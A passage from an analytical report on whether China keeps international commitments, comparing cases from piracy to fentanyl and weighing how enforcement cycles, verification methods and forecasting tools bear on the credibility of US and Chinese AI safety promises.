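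American customs officers and laboratories could check the result at their own border, and direct shipments from China soon fell to almost nothing. China enforced the rule through its ordinary drug laws. In November 2019 a court in Hebei province sentenced nine people in a smuggling case that Chinese and American police had investigated together. But Chinese suppliers then shifted to selling precursors, the chemicals used to make fentanyl, to Mexican gangs that made the drug themselves. Many precursors have legal uses, and China had promised much less about them.

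On 5 August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China suspended cooperation with the United States on drugs, along with talks on climate change and several other subjects. The 2019 ban stayed in force, but joint work that needed continuing effort, such as exchanging information and pursuing cases, stopped.

Cooperation resumed when Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023. In return, the United States lifted its trade restrictions on a forensic institute of China's police ministry the next day. A joint working group began meeting in January 2024, and that September China placed controls on three more fentanyl precursors.

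Trump increased the pressure on China in early 2025 with tariffs that reached 20 percent, which he justified by the flow of fentanyl. In October 2025 he halved them, and in November China restricted exports of 13 chemicals to North America. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the tariffs did not authorize them, and Trump turned to other trade laws. If China keeps enforcing its restrictions after the ruling, that would be better evidence of its own commitment than anything it did while those tariffs were part of the exchange.

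Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution argues that Beijing grants or withholds drug enforcement according to the state of its relationship with Washington. Chinese officials reply that American demand causes the problem, and that Washington spoiled the cooperation by punishing the police institute it was relying on. The record fits both descriptions, since both governments bargained with enforcement cooperation and got something in return.

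The effect on the drug supply is much harder to judge. American deaths from synthetic opioids roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022, even though China had kept its promise about finished fentanyl. They then fell sharply in 2024. Peter Reuter, Jonathan Caulkins and colleagues argued in *Science* in January 2026 that a fentanyl shortage helps explain the drop, and that Chinese action on precursors may have contributed to the shortage. China's contribution remains a hypothesis because nobody measures precursors as they leave Chinese factories.

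### The cases side by side

| | Intellectual property | CFC-11 | Commercial hacking | Fentanyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Promise** | Better laws (1992), then raids and factory closures (1995–96) | No production after 2010 | No state-backed theft of trade secrets for companies (2015) | Control of the whole drug class (2019), later of some precursors |
| **Who could check** | Foreign companies, with an interest in high estimates | Scientists outside China, continuously | Security firms for their own clients; spy agencies in secret | US customs for finished drugs; almost nobody for precursors |
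| **Enforcement in China** | Repeated campaigns | Two campaigns, then permanent controls on a raw material | A few arrests; any discipline was internal | Ordinary drug law, joint cases, new export controls |
| **When relations changed** | Raids followed tariff threats; piracy persisted | Continued through the trade war | US found violations during the trade war | Ban stayed, cooperation stopped for 15 months |
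| **Result** | Laws improved, piracy stayed high | Emissions back to their earlier level by 2019 | Large fall, disputed cause, later breach | Direct shipments nearly ended, precursors replaced them |

### Independent measurement

CFC-11 is the clearest success of the four cases and the best measured. Scientists measured it continuously without needing China's permission, and other governments trusted the results. The measurements also continued after the inspectors left, so a factory owner who resumed production might eventually be detected.

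The stations worked slowly, though. Emissions rose from about 2013, and the first paper came out in 2018. Air measurements also couldn't show which companies were responsible. The Environmental Investigation Agency identified the companies by buying samples.

The fentanyl case supports the same explanation. Compliance was good where American customs could inspect parcels, but the trade moved to chemicals that were harder to track. The hacking case fits the explanation less well, because measurement could detect a change but not prove who or what had caused it.

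The case of HFC-23, a second gas under the Montreal Protocol, shows that measuring emissions is not enough to reduce them. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make a common refrigerant. In 2015 China began a program to cut its HFC-23 emissions, and in 2021 it ratified an amendment that requires members to destroy the gas as far as practicable. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* that the Chinese and Indian measures should have cut global emissions by 87 percent between 2014 and 2017, but emissions rose.

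*Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder et al., 2025) estimated that eastern China alone emitted 5,600 tonnes in 2023, while China had reported 900 tonnes for the whole country. The region's emissions had fallen from 8,000 tonnes in 2019, so the measures may have had some effect, but the gap between reported and measured emissions has lasted for years. The problem is not limited to China, as eastern China accounted for about 40 percent of the world's unexplained emissions and monitoring does not reach several other producing countries.

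China's HFC-23 emissions fall under the same treaty as its CFC-11 emissions did, and some of the same stations monitor them, but the outcome has been much worse. One difference is that outsiders have not yet publicly caught a particular factory, as the Environmental Investigation Agency did with the foam makers. Another is that destroying HFC-23 takes continuous effort, so a plant can install an incinerator and run it less than it reports, much as power plants did with their scrubbers. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* concludes that countries have not destroyed as much of the gas as they reported.

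Measurement therefore seems to help most when someone can trace a reading to a particular offender and someone else has a reason to act on it. China was acutely embarrassed over CFC-11, and the treaty members controlled money it wanted, but on HFC-23 they have so far mostly asked for further reports.

### Few offenders, and separate disputes

A government might find it easier to keep promises that depend on a few visible companies. The pirated discs fit this idea, since Beijing could close 15 factories in a few weeks but not the many shops and stalls that sold the discs. CFC-11 was harder to control at first, because thousands of small workshops make foam and the illegal gas came from hidden sites. Beijing made more lasting progress when it turned to the 16 plants that supplied the raw material. Enforcers can sometimes create a short list of offenders by looking further up the supply chain.

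HFC-23 also counts against this explanation. A short list of targets makes enforcement easier, but it doesn't make the government willing to enforce. About two dozen Chinese factories matter, and incinerators can destroy 99.9 percent of the gas at little cost, according to Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*. Hacking is an even harder case, because some of the suspects worked for the state.

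The last possible explanation for why some commitments held is that they were kept separate from other disputes. CFC-11 was handled under a separate treaty with its own meetings and fund, and China's cooperation survived the trade war. Cooperation on fentanyl was not kept separate, and China suspended it because of the dispute over Taiwan. China's breach of its promise on hacking came to light, and may have grown, during the trade war.

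Linking a promise to other disputes also gets results. Tariff threats led China to close factories making pirated discs in 1996, and bargaining with the United States led to the fentanyl ban and later controls on precursors. Linkage appears to work well for starting enforcement but poorly for sustaining it, because a promise made in exchange for something weakens when that benefit disappears. Keeping a promise separate from other disputes has limits too. HFC-23 falls under the same well-insulated treaty as CFC-11, yet reported emissions still don't match atmospheric measurements.

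All three explanations predict a better outcome for CFC-11 than for the other original cases, so the four cases cannot show which one accounts for the difference. The cases are also not a representative sample. Each became well known because of a dispute, three of them with the United States. Commitments that China keeps quietly and breaches that nobody has noticed attract less research.

### Promises kept without campaigns

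Two lower-profile commitments suggest that enforcement can work without campaigns. The first is the original phase-out of CFCs. Between 1991 and 2010 China consolidated the production of ozone-destroying chemicals into about 50 companies, gave them shrinking quotas and inspected them often. The Multilateral Fund paid for part of the change. Yang counts this as full compliance. The illegal revival came later, among foam makers that the quota system covered poorly, so routine enforcement worked well on the companies it reached.

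China promised to cut tariffs when it joined the World Trade Organization, and its average tariff fell from around 15 percent in 2001 to about 10 percent within a few years. Customs officers answer to Beijing rather than to the provinces, which removes much of the principal-agent problem. Exporters who are overcharged also know it the same day and can complain to their own governments.

Neither promise required local officials to act against companies that their own province depended on. Perhaps that matters more than measurement, numbers or politics, and the promises China kept were the easier ones. The CFC phase-out is some evidence against this, because chemical companies lost a product, but they received money and a substitute to sell.

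## Do enforcement cycles make safety commitments less credible?

China's tariff cuts and its original CFC phase-out hurt few people who had the power to object, but promises about frontier AI would restrain companies that both Beijing and the provinces want to succeed. The credibility of such a promise depends on what reasons the government would have to keep it after coming to regret it.

### How promises become believable

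*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a promise more believable. They can tie their hands by doing something that will hurt them later if they back down, such as giving their word in front of voters who would punish them for breaking it. Or they can sink costs by spending resources they cannot recover, as when a government mobilizes troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. Fearon conceded that it was a puzzle why this logic does not hold in every real case.

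Xi's call in Shenzhen for human control of AI constrains him only weakly, because no opposition party or free press can punish him at home for dropping it. Holding back a finished model would require a real sacrifice up front. Democratic leaders may not be much more constrained by their promises, at least on AI safety. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it.

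Patell and Guest studied how the US government could reassure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe two problems that also apply to Chinese promises. The "power shift" problem is that a promise made when there is little to gain from breaking it must still hold when there is a great deal to gain. The "type shift" problem is that standard models of signaling assume a government's aims stay the same, but officials leave office or change their minds, so a sincere signal in 2026 may be poor evidence of the government's aims in 2029.

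In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) wrote that a ruler can make commitments credible by building a record of responsible behavior or by accepting rules that leave no room for breaking them. They found that a good record alone was very seldom enough, because rulers short of money eventually broke their word. In 1604–05 the English Crown took a forced loan of £111,891, nominally for one year, and it still owed £20,363 in December 1609. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown could not change the terms of its agreements without the consent of Parliament, which represented its lenders. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in the next nine years.

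A ruler's reputation is least reliable in an emergency. A king who might lose his throne in a war will seize money because he cares little about the interest rate he will pay in ten years. A government that thought losing the AI race would endanger its survival would be in much the same position, so its good record up to then would be a poor guide to whether it would keep its safety commitments.

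Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argued that giving more bodies a veto can make commitments more credible, depending on which interests the parties in a society represent. China's leadership can rewrite a regulation without the consent of any independent body, so for now the credibility of a Chinese safety commitment rests mainly on reputation.

### Unable or unwilling?

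Scholars of international law disagree about why states break agreements, and the answer affects how an outsider should interpret a period of lax enforcement. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that states seldom set out to break a treaty. They attributed most apparent violations to vague wording, governments' lack of capacity to carry out what they signed, and the time that large social and economic changes take. They also thought a treaty could work without perfect compliance, as long as the parties found the level of compliance acceptable.

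The 1972 treaty on antiballistic missiles shows how a country can test a vague term. The treaty allowed certain radars only "on the periphery" of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometers from its border, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then placed another near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometers from the nearest border. Some observers thought the American silence had contributed to that decision.

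Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states usually comply with treaties, but argued that states tend to sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. As an analogy, they imagined a school board member who finds as few wrong notes at concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75 percent as in one that has not, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked the possibility that the orchestras with less practice chose easier music.

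Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as the difference between what it requires and what a state would otherwise do. States gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so deterring them takes a heavier punishment. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. If each answers cheating by restoring its tariffs for two periods, they can sustain a cut of 5 percent. Even the threat of restoring them forever sustains a cut of only about 37 percent. Downs and colleagues also point to cheating that vague wording could not explain. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, the United States could convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two of its ships came closer to 36,000.

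If Chinese regulators inspect AI developers lightly between campaigns, the remedy depends on the reason. Other countries can help with money, training and test methods if the regulators lack the means to do more, but only monitoring and consequences will make much difference if they are reluctant to hurt a favored company. A lack of expertise would be a more convincing excuse than a lack of inspectors. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, describes tests for extreme risks in China and the United States as immature and mostly unstandardized, so even a determined regulator in either country might not know what to check.

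### The case for a discount

A skeptic's argument against China's safety commitments can be set out in four steps:

1. Safety commitments need steady enforcement, because a developer can train or release a dangerous model in any month of the year.
2. Chinese regulators enforce rules strictly only during campaigns.
3. Foreign governments cannot see how far enforcement falls off between campaigns.
4. Foreign governments should therefore give China's commitments less weight than the same words from a state with steady enforcement.

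The conclusion follows well enough if the premises are true, so the dispute is about whether they are true and how much enforcement cycles should reduce the credibility of safety commitments.

Some commitments, such as the incident channel between China and the United States, do not need inspectors. The channel requires a decision to open it and people who will answer the phone. When the two governments agreed to it, they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Qinglang campaigns have no bearing on whether such lines work.

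A hotline has a different weakness: a government can refuse to use it for political reasons. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two defense chiefs, and China declined. The AI channel also lacks basic public details. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what should happen after an alert.

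American specialists mostly recommend commitments of this lighter kind. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges about incidents, some based on public information. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was not yet a suitable framework, partly because negotiators lack the data. The skeptic's argument largely doesn't apply to these proposals, but Downs and colleagues would say that is because they ask little of governments. A promise to stop training a model that fails a test would still need someone to keep checking compliance.

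**Enforcement campaigns can deter violations between inspections.** Repeated rounds of central inspection narrowed the gap between influential factories and others even in a year without inspections, probably because owners expected the inspectors to return. This method should work better for large AI models than for air pollution, because training leaves more lasting evidence. Sulfur dioxide disperses, so inspectors can learn little about emissions from a few months earlier. A large training run takes weeks or months and leaves behind a model, computer logs, electricity bills and staff who remember it.

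The hypothetical firm from the discussion of campaigns had a 2 percent chance of getting caught in a quiet month. If next year's campaign had a 50 percent chance of finding evidence of the same offense, the firm's total chance of getting caught would be about 51 percent, and complying would cost far less than the expected fine. Beijing could also enforce the rules on AI without campaigns, because there are so few developers to watch.

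Both objections concern what Chinese regulators could do. So far, their AI campaigns have not covered severe risks, so developers have had no inspections on the subject that would make them fear more. For these risks, the lack of any enforcement is a bigger problem than the tendency of enforcement to come in peaks.

**Outsiders can test some Chinese models between campaigns.** Leading Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download. A foreign institute could put the same dangerous requests to every new release throughout the year and see whether safeguards weaken when no campaign is running. It could do this without entering China or getting the CAC's permission. Chinese institutions are also producing evidence. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Lab has built evaluations for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a cofounder of the American developer Anthropic, found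 the results similar to his company's.

Satellites can add to this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Satellite images can't show what the chips are computing, however. Foreigners could therefore monitor released models fairly well and large data centers moderately well, but would know almost nothing about models that companies don't release.

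### How much does unevenness matter?

If China banned a certain kind of training run and steady enforcement kept the chance of a violation at 1 percent a month, the chance of at least one violation in a year would be about 11 percent (1 − 0.99¹²). A campaign that eliminated the risk for three months, followed by nine lax months at 1.33 percent each, would lead to about the same yearly risk. A foreign government concerned with the risk over the whole year would have no reason to prefer one pattern to the other.

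If competitive pressure raised the chance in the nine lax months to 3 percent, the yearly figure would be about 24 percent. Most of the increase would come from the pressure rather than the campaigns. If pressure raised the steady 1 percent in the same proportion, to 2.25 percent, the yearly figure under steady enforcement would also be about 24 percent. Steady enforcement does better only if it reduces the effect of the pressure, for instance because inspectors who are always present notice when a company starts cutting corners.

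Campaigns can do real damage if they are badly timed. Suppose that without a campaign, the monthly chance of a violation is 1.33 percent in ordinary months and 4 percent in the three months after an American company releases a much better model. A three-month campaign right after the release leaves a yearly chance of 11 percent, compared with 18 percent if inspectors do the same amount of work in three ordinary months.

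| Pattern over a year | Monthly chance of a violation | Chance of at least one in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Steady enforcement | 1% in all twelve months | 11% |
| Campaign, then lax months | 0% for three, 1.33% for nine | 11% |
| The same, with pressure in the lax months | 0% for three, 3% for nine | 24% |
| Steady enforcement under the same pressure | 2.25% in all twelve months | 24% |
| Campaign misses the three tempting months | 0% for three, 1.33% for six, 4% for three | 18% |

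A foreign government should worry less about whether enforcement is uneven than about whether it is lax when developers have the strongest incentive to skip safety tests. There are reasons to think this would happen in China. In Singer and Sheehan's account of the policy cycle, leaders loosen the rules when they think the country is behind, which is also when that incentive is strongest. The CAC's two AI campaigns both began on 30 April, a date unrelated to when American companies release their models. Campaigns that follow a scandal also begin only after the harm has occurred.

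Even the perfectly steady regime in this example is inadequate if a single violation could be catastrophic. Over five years, an 11 percent yearly chance of a violation becomes a chance of about 45 percent, and a 24 percent yearly chance becomes about 75 percent. Outsiders who look only at the rhythm of Chinese enforcement may miss that its average level is too low.

### The American record

The United States has also reversed AI policies, and Chinese analysts have noticed. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and share safety test results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Because he did not need the consent of Congress or a court to do so, the order was a good precedent rather than a constraint, in North and Weingast's terms.

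At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States declined to sign a joint statement on AI that China signed. That June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The executive order of June 2026 brought back government evaluation of frontier models, but on a voluntary basis. EconoTimes reported that on 19 November Trump opposed global rules that could stifle AI, but said its harmful side needed careful management.

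American chip policy has changed even more often. Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed itself that July. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that rules issued in January 2026 required the chips to pass through the United States for testing and a share of the revenue to go to the American government. It adds that by the May summit the Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese buyers, each for up to 75,000 chips, but Nvidia had not delivered any. In November, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the tests of the two countries' goodwill after Shenzhen.

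Analysts at Fudan follow such shifts closely. They note that during the May visit, the US trade representative said chip controls were not a major topic, while Trump first said the subject had not come up, then said it had. They see the US government as torn between selling to China and holding it back, and they call chips a "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks. They note that the second round of the Geneva dialogue never reached the agenda after Trump's second term began. Still, they think the long-term prospects for cooperation are promising.

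Other Chinese specialists worry about motives. According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan warned that AI security should not become an all-purpose excuse for treating civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange as security threats. From that point of view, an American request to inspect Chinese developers could look like another export control. Scholars at Chinese institutions have reason to stay close to the official position in public, so their writings are better evidence of Beijing's public case than of its private doubts.

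The two sides also interpret the same events differently. Singer argues that the Geneva talks failed because the Americans came to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese came to get export controls lifted. Singer also opposes easing those controls in return for Chinese safety promises. If that view prevails, the United States will keep failing the test that Fudan's analysts have set for it and will regard the test as a bargaining tactic.

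American reversals happen in public, often on a predictable date, so a Chinese official knows that any order Trump signs may lapse after January 2029. Enforcement in a Chinese province, by contrast, can weaken without announcement. But China's leader has been in office since 2012 and does not face the regular change of government that ended Biden's order. The table applies the theories of credibility to both kinds of reversal.

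| What could make a promise credible | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Xi has spoken publicly for human control, but nobody at home can punish him for changing his mind | Voters and the press can punish a president, but may not mind a broken promise to a rival |
| Sinking costs | Campaigns against misuse; little visible spending on checking for severe risks | A federal testing center, with voluntary participation by developers |
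| Limits on discretion | The leadership can rewrite regulations alone | A president can revoke an order alone; Congress could pass a law but has not done so |
| Checks by the other side | None for unreleased models | None for unreleased models |

Neither column gives a rival much to rely on. If a foreign government discounts China's promises because enforcement may lapse, it should, to be consistent, also discount American promises that rest on one president's signature. Mutual distrust also reinforces itself, because a government that expects its rival to relax its rules has a reason to relax its own. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) observed that lawmakers in both countries seemed to be retreating from stricter rules for fear of falling behind the other. In the example above, that fear would push the lax months from 1.33 to 3 percent.

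### Checks that run all year

Verification can break this loop, because a government that can measure what developers do has less need to guess how strict another government's inspectors are. Atmospheric stations provided such measurements for CFC-11. For AI, Baker and colleagues divide verification into confirming that developers accurately describe their declared uses of large numbers of chips and confirming that there are no undeclared ones.

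Baker and colleagues describe six separate sources of evidence. Three would come from security features built into AI chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three would come from whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence gathering. These last three need little preparation, but they depend on employees being willing to talk, and a Chinese engineer who reported a violation to foreigners would be taking an enormous risk. Baker and colleagues think determined states could get around the hardware methods until researchers have made substantial progress.

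Some of that progress has come since. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a power meter outside the chips can detect a training run hidden among ordinary work, such as answering users' questions. Training makes power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm because thousands of chips work in step. Even the best evasion the researchers found escaped detection after a day in only about one run in seven, and it needed 93 percent more computation to produce an equally good model.

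In the example, a meter with that success rate would cut the monthly chance in the lax months from 3 percent to about 0.4 percent, and the yearly chance from 24 percent to about 4 percent. This estimate is generous because it assumes that every relevant data center has a meter and that someone acts on the alarm. But the meter would work just as well in a month without a campaign.

Hidden sites are the harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has located facilities holding only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it concentrated on large sites and traced most of the remaining chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking new chips to work because a few firms, such as TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, control the supply chain. But Fudan's analysts put Chinese-made AI chips at more than 41 percent of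 China's market in 2025, and tracking those chips would require Beijing to open its factories to inspection.

Some safety commitments are probably not worth making because nobody could verify them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the new techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Inspectors will not find every site with eight chips. Commitments about very large training runs or pre-release tests have a better chance of being verified.

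A company that promises to test its models could test a different model from the one it uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats ensuring that evaluations are authentic as a separate goal, alongside locating chips and checking what known chips are doing. App developers have switched off intrusive features during reviews, which suggests that this goal deserves attention.

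Stationing inspectors permanently on site is a long-standing remedy for intermittent enforcement. Scher notes that the American nuclear regulator has kept full-time resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. China did something similar when its environment ministry posted supervisors at the 16 plants that produced the raw material for CFC-11. Beijing could place evaluators from the central government, rather than the provinces, in each leading AI laboratory, and Washington could do the same. Each government would have to keep paying for the inspectors, and foreign visitors could confirm that they were there. Scher also mentions the right under the Chemical Weapons Convention to demand an inspection anywhere at short notice. No country has ever used it, which suggests that governments are reluctant to confront one another this way.

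Some smaller steps could come sooner. The two governments could define what counts as an incident, name the people who staff the channel and test it every month. A missed test call would show within a day that attention had slipped. The CAC could publish monthly figures, in consistent units, on refused filings and on penalties between campaigns, so that outsiders could see when enforcement weakens.

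Detection alone will not sustain a demanding promise. Downs and colleagues quote the title of Fred Iklé's article "After Detection—What?", and their model implies that the punishment has to outweigh the gain from cheating. Chips are the obvious thing to withhold. Baker and colleagues suggest that checking how buyers use exported chips could replace some blanket bans, so Chinese companies would risk losing their supply and American companies would risk losing a market. Beijing already suspects that chips routed through the United States for testing could come back with hidden backdoors, so both sides would have to examine any monitoring device before trusting it. The arrangement would also share a weakness with the fentanyl deals, because a promise made in exchange for chips would last only as long as the chips kept coming.

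## How far outsiders can forecast enforcement

Until governments can monitor each other's developers, outsiders have to forecast how strictly China will enforce its AI rules. Four narrow questions are easiest to answer and check: when a campaign will start, whom it will target, how severe it will be, and how long it will last. Whether there will be a crackdown on AI next year is a poor question to start from, because two people could watch the same year and disagree about whether one had happened.

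### Timing, target, severity and duration

Timing is the easiest part of enforcement to forecast, because the CAC plans its year in advance. On 21 February 2025 it named the misuse of AI as a central focus of that year's Qinglang series (China Daily, 2025). The AI campaign followed on 30 April, just under ten weeks later (Xinhua, *China launches special crackdown on abuse of AI technology*, 2025). The CAC still seems to have been working from a yearly plan in 2026, since a notice from that year begins by citing the work arrangements for the 2026 series (translated in Sinocism, *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright"*, 2026).

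Holidays also help outsiders predict when campaigns will start. The CAC announced month-long clean-ups shortly before the Spring Festival in both 2025 and 2026, according to *Monthlong online safety campaign kicks off* (China Daily, 2025) and *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* (Jiang, 2026). Both AI campaigns began on 30 April, the eve of the May Day holiday. If the CAC chose its dates at random, the second launch would have had about a 4 percent chance of falling within a week of the anniversary of the first.

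Political events probably did not decide when the campaigns began. The Politburo held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025, according to a reading list that the Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) gave its staff and students, and that year's campaign began five days later. But the CAC had announced its plan nine weeks before the session. The 2026 campaign began in the same week that the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" AI theft, as The Next Web noted, and two weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing. But it started on the same date as the 2025 campaign.

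Predicting when regulators will act against a single company is much harder. They stopped Ant's listing soon after Jack Ma's speech in October 2020, and no calendar would have helped outsiders predict that speech. The Party's calendar gives some guidance. Singer and Sheehan link the tighter political control of 2021 partly to the Party's hundredth anniversary, and the Party's next national congress is due in autumn 2027.

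Outsiders can forecast a campaign's general targets fairly easily because the notices list them. For example, the notice in AppInChina's *Announcement by the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission* (2026) names the sectors that inspectors will examine for misuse of personal data, including advertising, education, transport, healthcare and finance. It is harder to forecast which companies they will single out. Chinese companies try to find out through what Zhang calls "information intermediaries," mostly academics who advise the regulators and work closely with the companies. Foreigners can at least read what these academics publish.

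A list of campaigns is a poor guide to how severe enforcement will be, which depends more on economic conditions and on what the leadership thinks of an industry. The notice in Sinocism ordered a two-month drive against malicious rumors about businesses. An analyst who counted Qinglang campaigns would record this as tighter regulation, although its purpose was to protect companies.

The CAC usually announces a campaign's length at the start. The Spring Festival clean-ups were to last one month, the drive to protect businesses two, and the AI campaigns three and then four. An outsider can infer from this when the CAC expects to report, but not when a provincial office's attention will fade. Crackdowns on whole sectors have no announced length.

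### Two expert forecasts

Enough time has passed to check a forecast Zhang made in the spring of 2024. She told The Wire China that AI was at the very beginning of its regulatory cycle and that regulators were "highly unlikely" to act very aggressively against any large AI company.

She was right about severity. By early December 2026, no large AI developer had received a penalty comparable to those on Alibaba or Didi. She had also expected regulators to pursue individuals, and the offenders the CAC described in September 2026 were mainly people who post on social media. ByteDance, one of the companies she expected regulators to protect, received warnings and correction orders over labels, but these were mild.

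An analyst who assumed that 2025 and 2026 would look like 2023 would have done about as well as Zhang. Zhang also gave no date for the end of the lenient phase, so her forecast cannot be proved wrong while leniency lasts. When a crackdown comes, it will fit her model as the next phase of the cycle.

The more distinctive part of her model is its account of what could end the leniency. She said in The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* that a massive abuse of AI that threatened social stability could trigger a sudden shift to strict rules. No such abuse has occurred in China, so this prediction is untested.

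In July 2025 Singer and Sheehan thought China could move toward stronger control of AI. They expected the speed and extent to depend on the economy, with leaders readier to impose controls if it improved. Rules have moved roughly in that direction. An April 2026 overview by the law firm Han Kun lists new measures on AI services that imitate human interaction as the latest addition to a system that has largely taken shape. The 2026 campaign also covered more risks than the first, and officials promised faster work on an AI law. But there was still no crackdown on developers, and the courts were fairly lenient on software.

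But the economy did not clearly improve, so the condition they set for tighter control was not met. Either growth matters less than they thought, or Zhang is right that information control stays strict regardless of the economy. The new rules on human-like services, which cover what AI says to the public, would fit her explanation.

Singer and Sheehan's forecast is hard to score because its wording is compatible with almost any outcome. They wrote that the government "could" tighten, and that geopolitical tension or domestic unrest might change the balance. They also warned that the split between growth and technological confidence had made Beijing's moves harder than ever to anticipate. That warning has held up well for the severity of enforcement, but the start of the yearly AI campaign has become easier to forecast since they wrote.

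### The Policy Change Index

Foreign analysts have long searched the *People's Daily*, the Party's official newspaper, for hints about what the leadership will do next. Chan and Zhong (2018) automated the search in *Reading China*. Their Policy Change Index tracks the pattern of front-page stories. Senior officials control the newspaper closely, and its editors put what the leadership considers important on the front page, so an abrupt change in the pattern may mean that policy is about to change.

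The index works in four steps:

1. A machine-learning model studies five years of articles and learns to predict which ones appeared on the front page, from their text and details such as length and day of the week.
2. The model takes a test on a fifth of the articles from the same five years, which Chan and Zhong have kept back.
3. It takes the same test on articles from the following three months.
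4. The index is the difference between the two test scores. The five-year window then moves forward by one quarter and the process repeats.

Only 11.8 percent of the 1.9 million articles appeared on the front page, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 88 percent of the time. Chan and Zhong therefore use a measure called F1, which combines the share of the model's front-page guesses that were right with the share of real front-page stories it found. In an invented example, 12 of 100 articles are on the front page, and the model picks ten and gets eight right, for an F1 of 0.73. The next quarter, with 12 front-page articles again, it picks ten but gets only five right, for an F1 of 0.45. The index is the difference, 0.28, which would be a strong sign of change.

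The model's score can also jump upward. Before 1993, reformers and conservatives in the leadership disagreed, and the model had trouble learning the newspaper's priorities. When its score rose sharply in early 1993, Chan and Zhong examined samples of the articles and found that market reform had become a clear priority. A broad reform program followed that November. In early 2004 the score fell as stories about poverty, farmers and social security moved to the front page. The government slowed its market reforms the next year, five quarters after the drop.

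The index also moved before the Great Leap Forward of 1958 and the economic reforms of 1978. It did not move before the Cultural Revolution in 1966, which Mao prepared in secret, or the large stimulus package of 2008, a response to a foreign financial crisis. It missed the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989 altogether, and on 4 June the newspaper published a single article about it, barely a hundred words long. Chan and Zhong reported no major false alarms, and acknowledged that the index cannot show how long a new policy will last.

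The index might not have done so well in real time. As Chan and Zhong note, the model learned word meanings from *People's Daily* text up to 2017, even for its analysis of the 1950s, so it had some information from the future. Historians had also already decided which events mattered by the time the index was built.

Later forecasts are a better test. According to Zhong (2024), in *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves*, the index suggested in early 2019 that China would not make major concessions in its trade talks with the United States, and the talks broke down two weeks later. But in the 2020 deal, China made new promises on intellectual property, one of the areas where Chan and Zhong had doubted it would make credible commitments.

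*The "Value" of Propaganda*, by Chan and Zhong, describes a second index, for the Hong Kong protests of 2019. A model learned how the newspaper's language changed in the weeks before the Tiananmen crackdown, then matched each day's coverage of Hong Kong to the most similar date in 1989. On 5 August 2019, when the authorities held an anti-riot drill near the border, the coverage resembled that of 26 May 1989, nine days before the killings. Beijing did not send in the army but imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in June 2020, which an index built from one earlier crackdown could not have predicted.

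For AI, the index would be more useful for forecasting the policy cycle than for forecasting campaigns. A four-month drive by the CAC is probably too small to change the newspaper's priorities, and a sudden response to a scandal is the kind of event the index has missed. The index also needs someone to maintain it. Its public code had last changed in October 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Policy Simulation Library*.

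### Tournaments and AI forecasters

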